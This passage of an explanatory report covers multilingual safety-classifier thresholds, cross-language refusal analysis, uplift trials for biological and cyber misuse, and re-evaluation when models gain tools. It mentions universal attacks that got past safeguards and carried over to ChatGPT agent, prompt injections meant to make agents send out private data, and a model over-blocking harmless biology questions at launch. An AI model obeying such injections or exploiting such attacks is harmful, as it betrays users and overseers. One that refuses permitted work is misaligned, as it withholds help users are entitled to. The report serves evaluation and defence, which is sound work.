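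These error rates would not apply to ordinary traffic, because the harmless cases were deliberately hard. The guard models were also used outside their main task of judging requests to a chatbot. The roughly 140 hateful statements in each language came from only about 20 templates, so the results are less precise than they would be with 140 independent statements.

The authors also have a commercial interest. The paper discloses that Sabadin is the founder and chief executive of Tuteliq AB, Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Kingston is a senior advisor. Tuteliq sells tools that look for harmful patterns of behaviour across a conversation, in 27 languages, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *New partnership aims to boost early detection of online grooming* (2026). The company also maintains *TUT-100* (2026), a confidential benchmark designed to expose the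 gap between classifiers that read single messages and detectors that read whole conversations.

The paper argues more broadly that systems should detect behaviour rather than vocabulary. This argument favours such products, and the experiment doesn't test it. The error rates are easier to trust because they come from public test cases and open models, none of them Tuteliq's, and the authors released the outputs for each case.

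### One confidence threshold in 51 languages

Another study from October 2026, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues), shows that a shared threshold can treat languages unequally even when the answers are correct. It concerns general decisions rather than decisions about harm. The researchers sent three commercial services 1,000 home-assistant requests, each in English and 50 other languages. The services had to choose from fixed options to identify what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm. A request counted as handled automatically if the top option had a probability of at least 0.9. Otherwise it would go to a person.

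One service, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, correctly recognised a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, but only the English request passed the threshold for automatic handling. Overall, the service handled 59% of English requests automatically, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explains only part of the gap. Among requests that a service answered correctly in both English and another language, it handled the English version automatically more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the service.

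For gpt-6-luna, the gap between English and other languages did not show up in calibration error, because a service can be equally well calibrated in two languages and still be less certain in one of them. The researchers also fitted a separate threshold for each language, aiming for an error rate of 5% among automatically handled requests. On average, the services still automatically handled 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points more of the English requests than of those in other languages.

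If safety classifiers behave similarly, the effect on users will depend on what the threshold controls. A system that automatically passes only messages it confidently classifies as safe would send more harmless messages in other languages to review. A system that blocks only messages it confidently classifies as harmful would give speakers of those languages less protection.

Translating the inputs into English before classification reduced the 8.6-to-11.7-point gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With separate thresholds for the 5% error target, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points. Translation is riskier for a safety classifier than for an assistant that sets alarms, because it can remove the words that make a request harmful. In one multilingual set of harmful prompts, a translation turned a request about drugging a drink into one about stealing a drink.

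### Differential item functioning

A classifier's average score in a language can't show which kinds of request cause its errors. Exam designers look for a similar problem by testing questions for *differential item functioning*, or DIF. A question shows DIF if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. For example, a maths question about cricket scores might be harder for pupils who have never seen cricket than for pupils who are equally good at maths and have seen it.

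A difference in average results is not DIF, since one group may simply have learned more mathematics. A common method is to fit a logistic regression for each question:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=b_0+b_1 s+b_2 g+b_3\,s\,g$$

Here $s$ is a person's total score on the test, which stands in for ability, and $g$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If $b_2$ differs from zero and $b_3$ does not, the question is harder for one group by the same amount at every level of ability. If $b_3$ differs from zero, the size of the disadvantage depends on ability. The first case resembles a changed intercept, and the second resembles a changed slope.

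If many questions are unfair to one group, they also lower that group's total scores, so the method no longer compares people of equal ability. Exam designers therefore look for anchor items, which are questions that work the same way in both groups, and use them to put both groups' scores on a common scale.

### Applying the test to refusals in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) applied this idea to chat models. The models took the place of pupils, 315 harmful prompts took the place of questions, and a safe refusal counted as a correct answer. The study therefore tests models' refusals, not safety classifiers. It covered 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged whether the roughly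 1.9 million responses were safe.

Zhang and colleagues modelled the chance that configuration $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ as

$$P(\text{safe})=\sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds into a probability.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\theta_j$ | How safely the configuration responds in general |
| $\delta_{jL}$ | How much that differs in this language |
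| $\beta_i$ | How hard the prompt is to refuse in English |
| $\gamma_L$ | How much harder all prompts are in this language |
| $\tau_{iL}$ | How much harder this prompt is beyond that (the DIF) |
| $\alpha_i$ | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

Suppose $\alpha_i$ is 1, $\delta_{jL}$ is 0 and $\theta_j$ exceeds $\beta_i$ by 2. The chance of a safe response in English is then 88%. If all prompts are 0.5 harder in Swahili, the chance falls to 82%. If this prompt is a further 1 harder in Swahili, the chance falls to 62%. The common difficulty $\gamma_L$ is like a separate intercept for each language. Such an intercept would not correct for $\tau_{iL}$, the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in that language.

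The data alone can't separate these two terms. If every prompt is 0.5 harder in Swahili, the model fits equally well with $\gamma_L=0.5$ and every $\tau_{iL}=0$, or with $\gamma_L=0$ and every $\tau_{iL}=0.5$. Zhang and colleagues therefore set all the language terms to zero in English and chose anchor prompts for which the model assumes $\tau_{iL}$ is close to zero. To choose them, they discarded prompts that almost all or almost no responses handled safely, then kept the 40 that behaved most similarly across languages on a standard DIF statistic. The model also pulls $\tau_{iL}$ for the other prompts towards zero unless the data support a difference.

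Choosing anchors is partly circular, because finding prompts without DIF requires the common scale that the anchors are supposed to provide. If the anchors are all 0.5 harder in Swahili, the model will treat that 0.5 as part of the language's general difficulty and make fair prompts look 0.5 too easy. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When half of the prompts had DIF, with equal numbers harder and easier, only 4% of the chosen anchors had it. When all the prompts with DIF were harder, 60% of the chosen anchors had it, which is worse than choosing at random. In a simulation closer to the real data, the share ranged from 2.5% to 27%, but the researchers based that simulation on estimates from their own anchors.

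Still, adding the prompt-specific terms $\tau_{iL}$ raised the model's AUROC for predicting safe responses on held-out data from 0.888 to 0.940, so a single adjustment per language would miss real differences between prompts. The prompts with the most extra difficulty were more often about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than about discrimination. The choice of reference language affected which prompts stood out. The lists of the 100 most affected prompts under two different reference languages shared roughly 55 on average.

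Measured translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, although severe mistranslations accounted for some extreme values. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of those 12 referred to American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the new language.

### Models that fail most in English

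Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, although earlier research had led them to expect the worst results in languages with little training data. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses in English were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Many GPT configurations followed the expected pattern and failed most often in Swahili or Javanese.

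The number 22 overstates the independent evidence, because settings of the same model behave alike. Counting each model once, at its standard setting, gives 6 of 16. Correcting for failures to understand the other languages changed the Grok models' unsafe rate by less than one percentage point, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their results.

With another set of harmful prompts, 22 configurations again failed most in English, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of this group, and eight GPT configurations had joined it. The pattern seems to be real, but it depends on the prompts as well as the model. Both sets relied on translation, so the attacks may have been less effective outside English. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, though they have not identified the cause.

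A company therefore shouldn't assume that a less common language always needs a stricter threshold. It has to test its own classifier to learn which way to move the threshold and by how much.

### When a separate threshold is enough

A separate threshold for a language is enough if the classifier ranks harmful text above harmless text there and its scores have shifted by about the same amount for every kind of request. A company can check the shift with a simpler version of the DIF test. It labels items in both languages and fits

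$$\log\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{1-P(\text{harmful})}=a+b\,\ell(x)+c\,g+d\,t+e\,g\,t$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the classifier's log-odds, $g$ is 1 for the new language and $t$ is 1 for a topic such as weapons. A clear value of $c$ with $e$ near zero suggests that a single correction for the language will do. If $e$ is large, the classifier misjudges the topic differently in the new language, and moving the threshold for the whole language would hide this. A language with few labels may leave $e$ too uncertain to settle the question.

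A threshold fitted on a small sample of a language can work less well than the English threshold. Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 83 labelled requests per language, again aiming for an error rate of at most 5%. On held-out requests, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17 of 51 languages with the language's own threshold, and in 12 with the English threshold. The held-out samples were small too, but the main reason is that if a company picks the lowest threshold that meets a limit in its sample, the true error rate will be above the limit about half the time.

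A company can demand stronger evidence before it accepts a threshold. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of no errors in 45 automatically handled requests would be $0.95^{45}$, or just under 10%. Handling 45 requests without an error is therefore enough to accept one threshold, chosen in advance, with 90% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. In practice, the services made some errors and handled only some of the requests automatically. With 300 labels per language, this kind of test approved a threshold in 63% and 55% of trials for two of the services, but only 11% for gpt-6-luna.

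Checking for both false positives and misses takes more labels. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that it takes about 200 cases per language to detect that one language has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%, and about 800 to detect a rate of 15%. Even for the larger difference, checking 50 languages would require 20,000 labels, with 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each language. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, finding 200 harmful ones by random sampling would mean reviewing about 200,000 requests per language. Sampling more heavily from requests that the classifier scores highly reduces the work, but it helps least in languages where the classifier ranks requests badly.

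Some gap between languages will also appear by chance. If the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages and a company tests 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by about 9 percentage points on average. A gap of that size is not enough on its own to justify a new threshold for the worst-scoring language.

If a classifier separates harmful from harmless text better in some languages than in others, setting a separate threshold for each language can equalise only one kind of error. PolyGuard's AUROC was 0.87 in English and 0.59 in Arabic. If its scores for harmful and harmless text followed bell curves of equal width, thresholds that flagged 5% of the harmless statements resembling hateful ones in both languages would catch about 48% of the hateful statements in English and 9% in Arabic. Catching 48% in Arabic would mean flagging about 35% of the harmless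 ones. The company would have to either block more of Arabic speakers' harmless statements or protect them less from hateful ones.

The company also has to identify the language before it can apply the right threshold. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) notes that widely used language-identification tools are more likely to mistake African American English for another language. Messages that mix languages or scripts may not fit any threshold well, and attackers can switch to the language with the most lenient threshold.

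When the ranking is poor, the company needs to change the classifier or its instructions. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models that read a written policy along with each conversation. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had an F1 score of 95.1% when both were in English, 81.5% when only the conversations were in African languages, and 52.0% when the policies were too. Keeping the policy in English may therefore be an easy way to improve some models' results, though Qwen3Guard did better with the translated policy. Most of the translations were machine-generated, and native speakers checked only a small sample.

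Retraining a classifier takes far more data than recalibrating it. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) used about 25,000 training items per language, many of them machine translations, to build a guard model for ten Indian languages. They report that it outperformed an earlier multilingual guard model. They also report a test, which they call a calibration analysis, in which the model blocked no harmless prompts. However, a false-positive rate at one setting doesn't show whether the model's scores are accurate as probabilities.

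A classifier that does well on one multilingual test set may do poorly on another. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the larger Qwen3Guard model, in its more lenient mode, had an F1 score of 0.84 on one set of multilingual prompts and 0.52 on a harder one. Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language until the classifier passes a test on text from the company's own users. Those reviewers should also read a random sample of unflagged messages.

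## Does uplift measured in one group of people hold for another?

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the people who take part in it. Most participants are students or paid volunteers, while the people a developer worries about may be more skilled, more determined or better funded. A developer can check a classifier by labelling items from its new users, but it can't recruit a sample of attackers for a trial. It has to estimate how much the model would help attackers from how much it helped the participants.

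### What a trial's result averages over

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models, then compared how many in each group completed a series of laboratory tasks. The uplift they measured is an average over these particular people, working under these particular conditions:

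| Trait | In the trial |
|---|---|
| Skill | At most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods |
| Motivation | Hourly pay, and a bonus for completing the protocol |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks, with no study outside them |
| Resources | A fully equipped laboratory, with materials provided |
| Practice with models | A four-hour introduction before the trial |

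An attacker could differ on every row, and the differences wouldn't all change uplift in the same direction. A person with a year to spare might learn to use the model well, but would also have more time to learn the material without it.

The comparison also measures the effect of having access to a model, not the effect of using it. *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment* (2022) makes the same distinction for medical trials and warns that patients elsewhere may follow their assigned treatment much more or less closely than those in the trial. In the laboratory trial, some participants with access barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for advice. Heavier users were not clearly more successful on the one task where the researchers could check. This doesn't show that heavy use is useless, because participants chose how much to use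 the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

A trial that pays everyone to try can't show whether a model makes more people try. Suppose 100 people attempt a task with a 1% success rate, so the expected number of successes is one. If a model raises the success rate to 1.4% and also leads another 200 people to attempt the task, the expected number rises to 4.2. The trial could detect only the change from 1% to 1.4%.

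### Carrying the effect to a different mix of people

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) uses *generalise* for applying a trial's result to a population whose members were all eligible for the trial, and *transport* for applying it to a population that includes ineligible people. Transporting is harder because nobody like the ineligible people took part in the trial.

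The formula is the same in both cases. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, write the average effect in the target population as a weighted average of the effects in its subgroups:

$$\Delta_T=\sum_x p_T(x)\,\Delta_S(x)$$

Here $p_T(x)$ is the share of the target population in subgroup $x$, and $\Delta_S(x)$ is the uplift the trial measured in that subgroup, in percentage points. This is the same idea as reweighting a classifier's test items to match a new case mix.

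Take a model that raises the success rate of novices by 2 points and that of trained people by 15. In a group that is 80% novices, the average uplift is

$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 15=4.6$$

and in a group that is 30% novices, it is

$$0.3\times 2+0.7\times 15=11.1$$

If a developer measured an uplift of 4.6 points in the first group and reported that figure for the second, it would understate the second group's uplift by more than half, even though the model helps each kind of person by the same amount in both groups.

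The calculation depends on several assumptions. Randomisation must have made the two arms of the trial comparable. Within each subgroup, people in the target population must gain as much on average as the participants did, so the subgroups have to capture every trait that affects uplift and is more common in one group than the other. The trial must also have included people from every subgroup, and the model, its tools and the task must be the same as in the trial.

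The assumption of equal gains within subgroups is the hardest to defend. A trial can record participants' years of training, but not easily their willingness to keep going after months of failure. The laboratory trial's entry rules also excluded professional biologists, so if a developer applies its results to them, the formula requires an effect that nobody has measured.

Even when every subgroup appears in the trial, reweighting can make the estimate much less precise. Suppose the invented trial had 150 participants, 120 novices and 30 trained people, with 15 of the trained people in each arm. Suppose also that 3% of novices and 20% of trained people succeed without the model. The 95% interval for uplift would run from about −4 to +13 percentage points for the trial's own mix. For the group that is 30% novices, it would run from about −11 to +33, because the 30 trained people would account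 for 70% of the weight.

### The prediction depends on the scale

With those success rates, the model raises novices from 3% to 5% and trained people from 20% to 35%. The increase is 2 percentage points for novices and 15 for trained people, more than seven times as large. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it, is similar, at 1.67 for novices and 1.75 for trained people. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that uplift is the same in two groups is unclear unless it specifies which measure it uses.

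The choice matters most when a developer has no subgroup results and knows only the target population's baseline, which is how often people there succeed without the model. It then has to assume that some measure of the effect stays constant. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) lists formulas for doing this. If $b$ is the baseline in the target, the predicted success rate with the model is

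$$b+\text{RD},\qquad b\cdot\text{RR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\text{OR}\cdot b}{1-b+\text{OR}\cdot b}$$

depending on whether the risk difference (RD), the risk ratio (RR) or the odds ratio (OR) stays constant. The table applies them to a trial in which the model raised success from 5% to 7%, for a target population with a baseline of 40%.

| Measure held constant | Value in the trial | Predicted success with the model |
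|---|---|---|
| Difference | 2 points | 42% |
| Odds ratio | 1.43 | 49% |
| Risk ratio | 1.40 | 56% |

The same trial predicts an uplift of 2, 9 or 16 points, depending on which measure is used. More data from the same kind of participants would not show which prediction is right, because all three measures describe those participants equally well.

Comparing failure rates instead of success rates gives another answer. The failure rate in the trial fell from 95% to 93%, a ratio of 0.979. Applying that ratio to the target population's 60% baseline failure rate predicts a success rate of about 41%. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) gives a medical example in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect from 2% to 3%. For patients with a baseline risk of 10%, the predicted risk is 15% if the drug multiplies the chance of having the side effect by the same ratio as before,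 but 10.9% if it multiplies the chance of avoiding it by the same ratio as before.

Switching from an outcome to its opposite can reverse which group seems more affected. In an example from *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021), the ratio for one outcome is 0.78 for men and 0.67 for women, which suggests a stronger effect on women. For the opposite outcome, the ratio is 3.00 for men and 1.14 for women, which suggests a stronger effect on men.

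One way to choose a measure is by how the model helps. If it only turns would-be failures into successes, the ratio of failures seems natural, though using it assumes the model prevents the same share of failures in each group. A trained person who fails may be one mistake away from success while a novice may be ten away, so a model that fixes one mistake would prevent a much larger share of the trained people's failures.

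Colnet and colleagues make a general case for measuring effects as differences. Differences average simply across subgroups, unlike odds ratios. Applying a difference to another group also requires adjusting only for traits that change the effect, rather than for every trait that predicts success. They show that this advantage holds only at some baselines when the outcome is yes or no. For example, a gain of 15 percentage points can't apply to people who already succeed 90% of the time. In their example, a blood-pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke by 8 points in patients at moderate risk and by 0.6 points in patients at mild risk, but the risk ratio was 0.6 for both.

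A safer method is to carry over the success rates with and without the model separately for each subgroup, then calculate the uplift. This works for any measure of uplift, though researchers have to account for more traits. It also requires trials to publish these subgroup rates instead of a single uplift figure.

### What the laboratory trial found

The main outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues was whether participants completed three core tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7.

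How surprising this is again depends on the scale. Subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with the models and 12% without them. That gain of 15 points is well outside the trial's interval for the difference, but the corresponding risk ratio of 2.25 is inside its interval for the ratio. The trial therefore contradicts the forecast of how many more people would succeed, but doesn't rule out the forecast that models would roughly double the success rate. If we apply the upper ends of the two intervals to a group with a baseline success rate of 40%, the difference predicts 47% and the ratio predicts more than 100%.

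The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. At the baseline they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they had not planned. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 for a typical new task (0.74 to 2.62). The second estimate allows for new people and new tasks, but only ones like those in the trial, so it is weak evidence that uplift for a trained biologist would also be below 2.6-fold.

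Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. With the models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without them (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people completed the step with models than without them. These 21 results are not independent, because the same people went through the steps in order. Partial progress matters for risk if a more persistent person would have turned it into success.

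Hong and colleagues also tested whether uplift depended on reasoning ability, prior biology experience or prior experience with language models. They found no clear differences (P = 0.90, 0.27 and 0.12), but these tests were weak. They covered only the cell-growing task, and a difference in uplift between two halves of a sample is much harder to detect than an overall uplift of the same size. The interval for such a difference here would be about ±30 points. The entry rules had also removed most of the variation in experience, so even a larger trial with the same rules would provide little evidence about skilled people.

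### People, tasks and models in other trials

Earlier laboratory evidence was more limited. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with results consistent with uplift but too few participants to measure its size. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a survey of seven developers, lists only Anthropic as having run an uplift trial. That trial had 8 to 10 people per group, who spent up to two days writing a plan. It measured the quality of the plan rather than the participants' ability to carry it out.

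Tasks done on a computer have produced much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology questions and coding problems, and found that those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The participants were similar to those in the laboratory trial and some of the models were the same, so the difference in results is probably mostly due to the tasks. A novice can submit a model's answer to a computer task, but a laboratory task still requires someone to do the work by hand and notice when it goes wrong. Models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them, which suggests that the novices' accuracy came mostly from the models.

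Even so, 4.16 and 1.42 measure different quantities. The first compares accuracy on questions, and the second compares success on physical tasks. The written and multiple-choice results also came from only ten people, who each alternated between working with and without the models. Novices with models outscored experts on three of four benchmarks, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. This result therefore doesn't show that a model turns a novice into an expert.

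The best evidence on how uplift differs between people comes from cybersecurity. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the easiest series of challenges, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. This is the reverse of the invented example. Taken at face value, these figures imply an uplift of 15.4 points for a group that is 80% novices and 8.9 points for one that is 30% novices.

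But most of the trial's estimates for completing a whole series were not statistically significant, and the technical participants may have had less room to improve. If a model raised novices' success rate from 40% to 58% and technical people's from 90% to 95%, the gains would be 18 and 5 percentage points, but the odds ratio would be about 2.1 in both groups. Almost nobody succeeded on the harder challenges with or without AI, so those challenges can't show which group benefits more. Safeguards may also have reduced the uplift. Half the participants with AI had requests refused, whereas Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers.

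Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a laboratory protocol. Twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18. They did significantly better than six people who had only the internet, but fell well short of Anthropic's benchmark for notable capability, an average below 1.8. People using earlier models averaged 6.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the still older Opus 4.5, so the newer model did not always have the better result. The Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, which may explain part of its advantage over the Opus 4.6 group. With about ten people in each group, chance may also explain part of that difference, and part of the improvement with Mythos Preview.

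Mythos Preview produced five protocols without a human participant, and they averaged 4.0 failures, about the same as those from the biologists who used it. The users' training may therefore have added little on this written task. In a later exercise with Mythos 5, teams of generalist biologists did better overall than teams with specialists in the relevant field. Anthropic took this as some of its strongest evidence that the model could replace rare expertise. But the exercise only compared these teams with each other, and measuring uplift would require similar teams working without the model.

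Participants' own reports can't replace that comparison. Over the weeks of the laboratory trial, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those with them became less convinced that the models had helped.

None of these studies measures how much a current model helps trained people with physical laboratory work. Combining the novices' laboratory result with the experts' written result wouldn't provide that measurement, because the two results differ in participants, task, model and outcome.

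### Why nobody can fit an intercept

When a medical risk score predicts too many deaths in a new hospital, doctors can count the actual deaths and correct the score's intercept. For uplift, the equivalent would be to count successful attacks by people in the target population, with and without the AI model. Such attacks are so rare that developers have almost none to count.

With no recorded attacks, the calculation has no finite answer. Logistic regression finds the intercept that makes the observed outcomes most probable, and if every outcome is "no attack", a lower intercept always fits better, so the fitted risk shrinks towards zero however dangerous the model is. If developers knew how many people had tried and failed, they could at least calculate an upper limit on the risk, of about $3/N$ for $N$ failed attempts at 95% confidence, but people who plan an attack and give up rarely tell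 anyone.

A few recorded attacks wouldn't show whether uplift measured in one group holds for another. Recorded attacks could increase because of uplift, but also because more people try, safeguards weaken or detection improves, and nobody can randomly assign attackers to work without the model.

Researchers therefore measure success on substitute tasks, but they have no data on how uplift on those tasks translates into uplift for an attack. If an attack took five independent steps and a model multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the overall chance by 5.8. But if a sixth step stopped nearly everyone and the model didn't help with it, nearly everyone would still fail. Trials of individual steps can't confirm that the list of steps is complete. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its tests of Mythos 5, where it couldn't check in practice whether the model's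 biological designs would work.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Since developers can't calibrate the final estimate, they have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Anthropic has tended to apply stronger safeguards when it can't exclude a danger. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 provided the level of uplift that calls for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards (*System card*, 2025). For Mythos 5, it said it would assume the model could help with existing chemical and biological weapons unless it had compelling evidence otherwise.

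The case for this approach rests on one of the two possible errors being worse than the other. If going without needed safeguards does 100 times as much harm as applying unneeded ones, safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance that they are needed exceeds about 1%. A null result from a small trial can't bring the chance that low. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. A non-significant result from a trial with 36% power, tested at the 5% level, lowers the chance of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%. With 90% power, the chance would fall to about 10%. The laboratory result was slightly unfavorable to the models, so it is somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than this calculation suggests.

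Timing adds to the case. An author of the laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show danger may have none ready. The author accepts some extra risk between trials if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, but not if the release is irreversible.

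Critics can object that such a judgement is untestable. No trial can prove that uplift is zero, and supporters of safeguards can always reply that the participants were too inexperienced or too few. In the example above, a single trial would need about 99% power for a null result to lower the chance of a doubling to 1%. A rule that no affordable trial could overturn is hardly based on evidence. It also burdens legitimate users, such as the people whose harmless biology questions Claude Fable 5 blocked at launch.

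The objection applies equally to judgements that a model is safe enough. When Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons, it gave less weight to impressive short-term results, partly because AI tends to perform less well in real settings than on well-defined tests. That may be right, and the gap between the two novice studies in biology supports it. But METR's post raises the opposite possibility, that trials understate what people can achieve once they learn to use a model or build tools around it. Nobody has measured how large either effect is for skilled attackers, so a developer can justify a higher or lower estimate by choosing which effect to adjust for.

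Repeated trials would answer part of the objection. Null results from two independent trials, each with 90% power, would lower the chance in the example from 50% to about 1%, if both trials tested the same model on the kind of people who cause concern. METR's post proposes about two trials a year and puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, similar to the cost of some biology benchmarks. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

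A developer can also state before a trial which result would lead it to add or remove safeguards, for which group of people and on which scale. Committing to numbers in advance helped the experts who forecast the laboratory trial's results see that they had expected too much uplift. According to METR's post, several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk.

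## What must be measured again when a model moves to a new product or access tier?

An evaluation result describes a model used with particular tools, effort, safeguards and users. When a developer changes one of these, part of the earlier evidence still holds, and which part depends mostly on the direction of the change. If a model can already write a working exploit for a software flaw, giving it a web browser won't remove that ability, because a user can tell it not to use the browser. But a model that failed without a browser might succeed with one. Similarly, if the developer allows more attempts or weakens safeguards, evidence of danger usually still holds, but evidence of safety may not.

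| What changes | Evidence that usually survives | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Test questions, human baselines, known attacks | All scores, and whether each attack still works |
| More tools | Harmful tasks the model could already do | Tasks it failed, and attacks that use the tools |
| More effort | Harmful tasks the model could already do | Tasks it failed or rarely completed |
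| Safeguards | Capability measured with safeguards off | Misses, false positives and resistance to attack |
| Users | What the model can do in expert hands | Harm rate, correct labels, error rates and costs |

### A new model

Attacks found on one model are worth trying on the next. While testing OpenAI's o3 model with an early set of safeguards, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which are methods that get past safeguards on many different requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), all seven later worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web, run code and read a user's files. OpenAI then patched them.

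Evaluation scores need to be measured again, and the new scores can't be compared directly with old ones if the test has also changed. OpenAI had replaced many of its hacking challenges before it tested ChatGPT agent, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new set. So OpenAI reran two older models on those challenges and found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as they did. It would have looked much weaker if OpenAI had compared it with the older models' original scores.

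A small change to a test can reverse a ranking. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology test to support newer models' thinking settings. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a difference of that size can matter near a cut-off. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one long virology task, where Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

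Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise. Suppose each of five models scores 3 points higher than the one before, on a test that can't reliably detect differences below 5 points. No single step looks significant, but the last model is 12 points above the first. OpenAI gave a similar reason for treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology in July 2025. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) defines this threshold as the ability to meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it judged that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

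When OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High a few weeks later, it reused the threat model and list of dangerous topics it had prepared for ChatGPT agent. Such work carries over well because it describes what attackers need and depends little on which model they use.

### More tools

New tools can improve some of a model's abilities and leave others unchanged. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, compared ChatGPT agent with o3 and found that they performed about equally on tasks that gain little from looking things up, so o3's results there remained a fair guide. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. With only ten questions, a model with a 15% chance of answering each correctly would get at least four right about one time in twenty. The result still fits SecureBio's other observations, such as ChatGPT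 agent's more accurate citations of obscure publications.

A product's tools can also change during a test. While SecureBio was asking another set of questions, ChatGPT agent stopped running long chains of searches and code and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. It then scored below o3. Those scores measure the shortened version, so they are weak evidence of what the full product could do.

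Tools can inflate a score as well. If a model finds a test's answers online, it can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI had earlier reported that o3 with browsing scored 43% on a test of fixing laboratory protocols, and the score fell after OpenAI did more to remove this kind of contamination. A developer therefore has to ask whether an attacker could look up the same help. If so, the higher score may be the relevant one, but if the model merely found the answer key, the score is too high.

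Some risks arise only when a model has tools, such as prompt injections that tell an agent to send a user's private data elsewhere. In tests where the agent would have had to act to fetch the data, ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of such attacks, compared with 75% for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, when it ran on o3. ChatGPT agent also refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 98% for Operator on o3. Yet it did better than o3 in every category of OpenAI's harder tests of ordinary harmful requests. Good results in chat therefore didn't predict good results on these new tasks. The 67% measures only the model's own behaviour, and OpenAI added other defences, including filters and asking the user to confirm certain actions.

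### More effort

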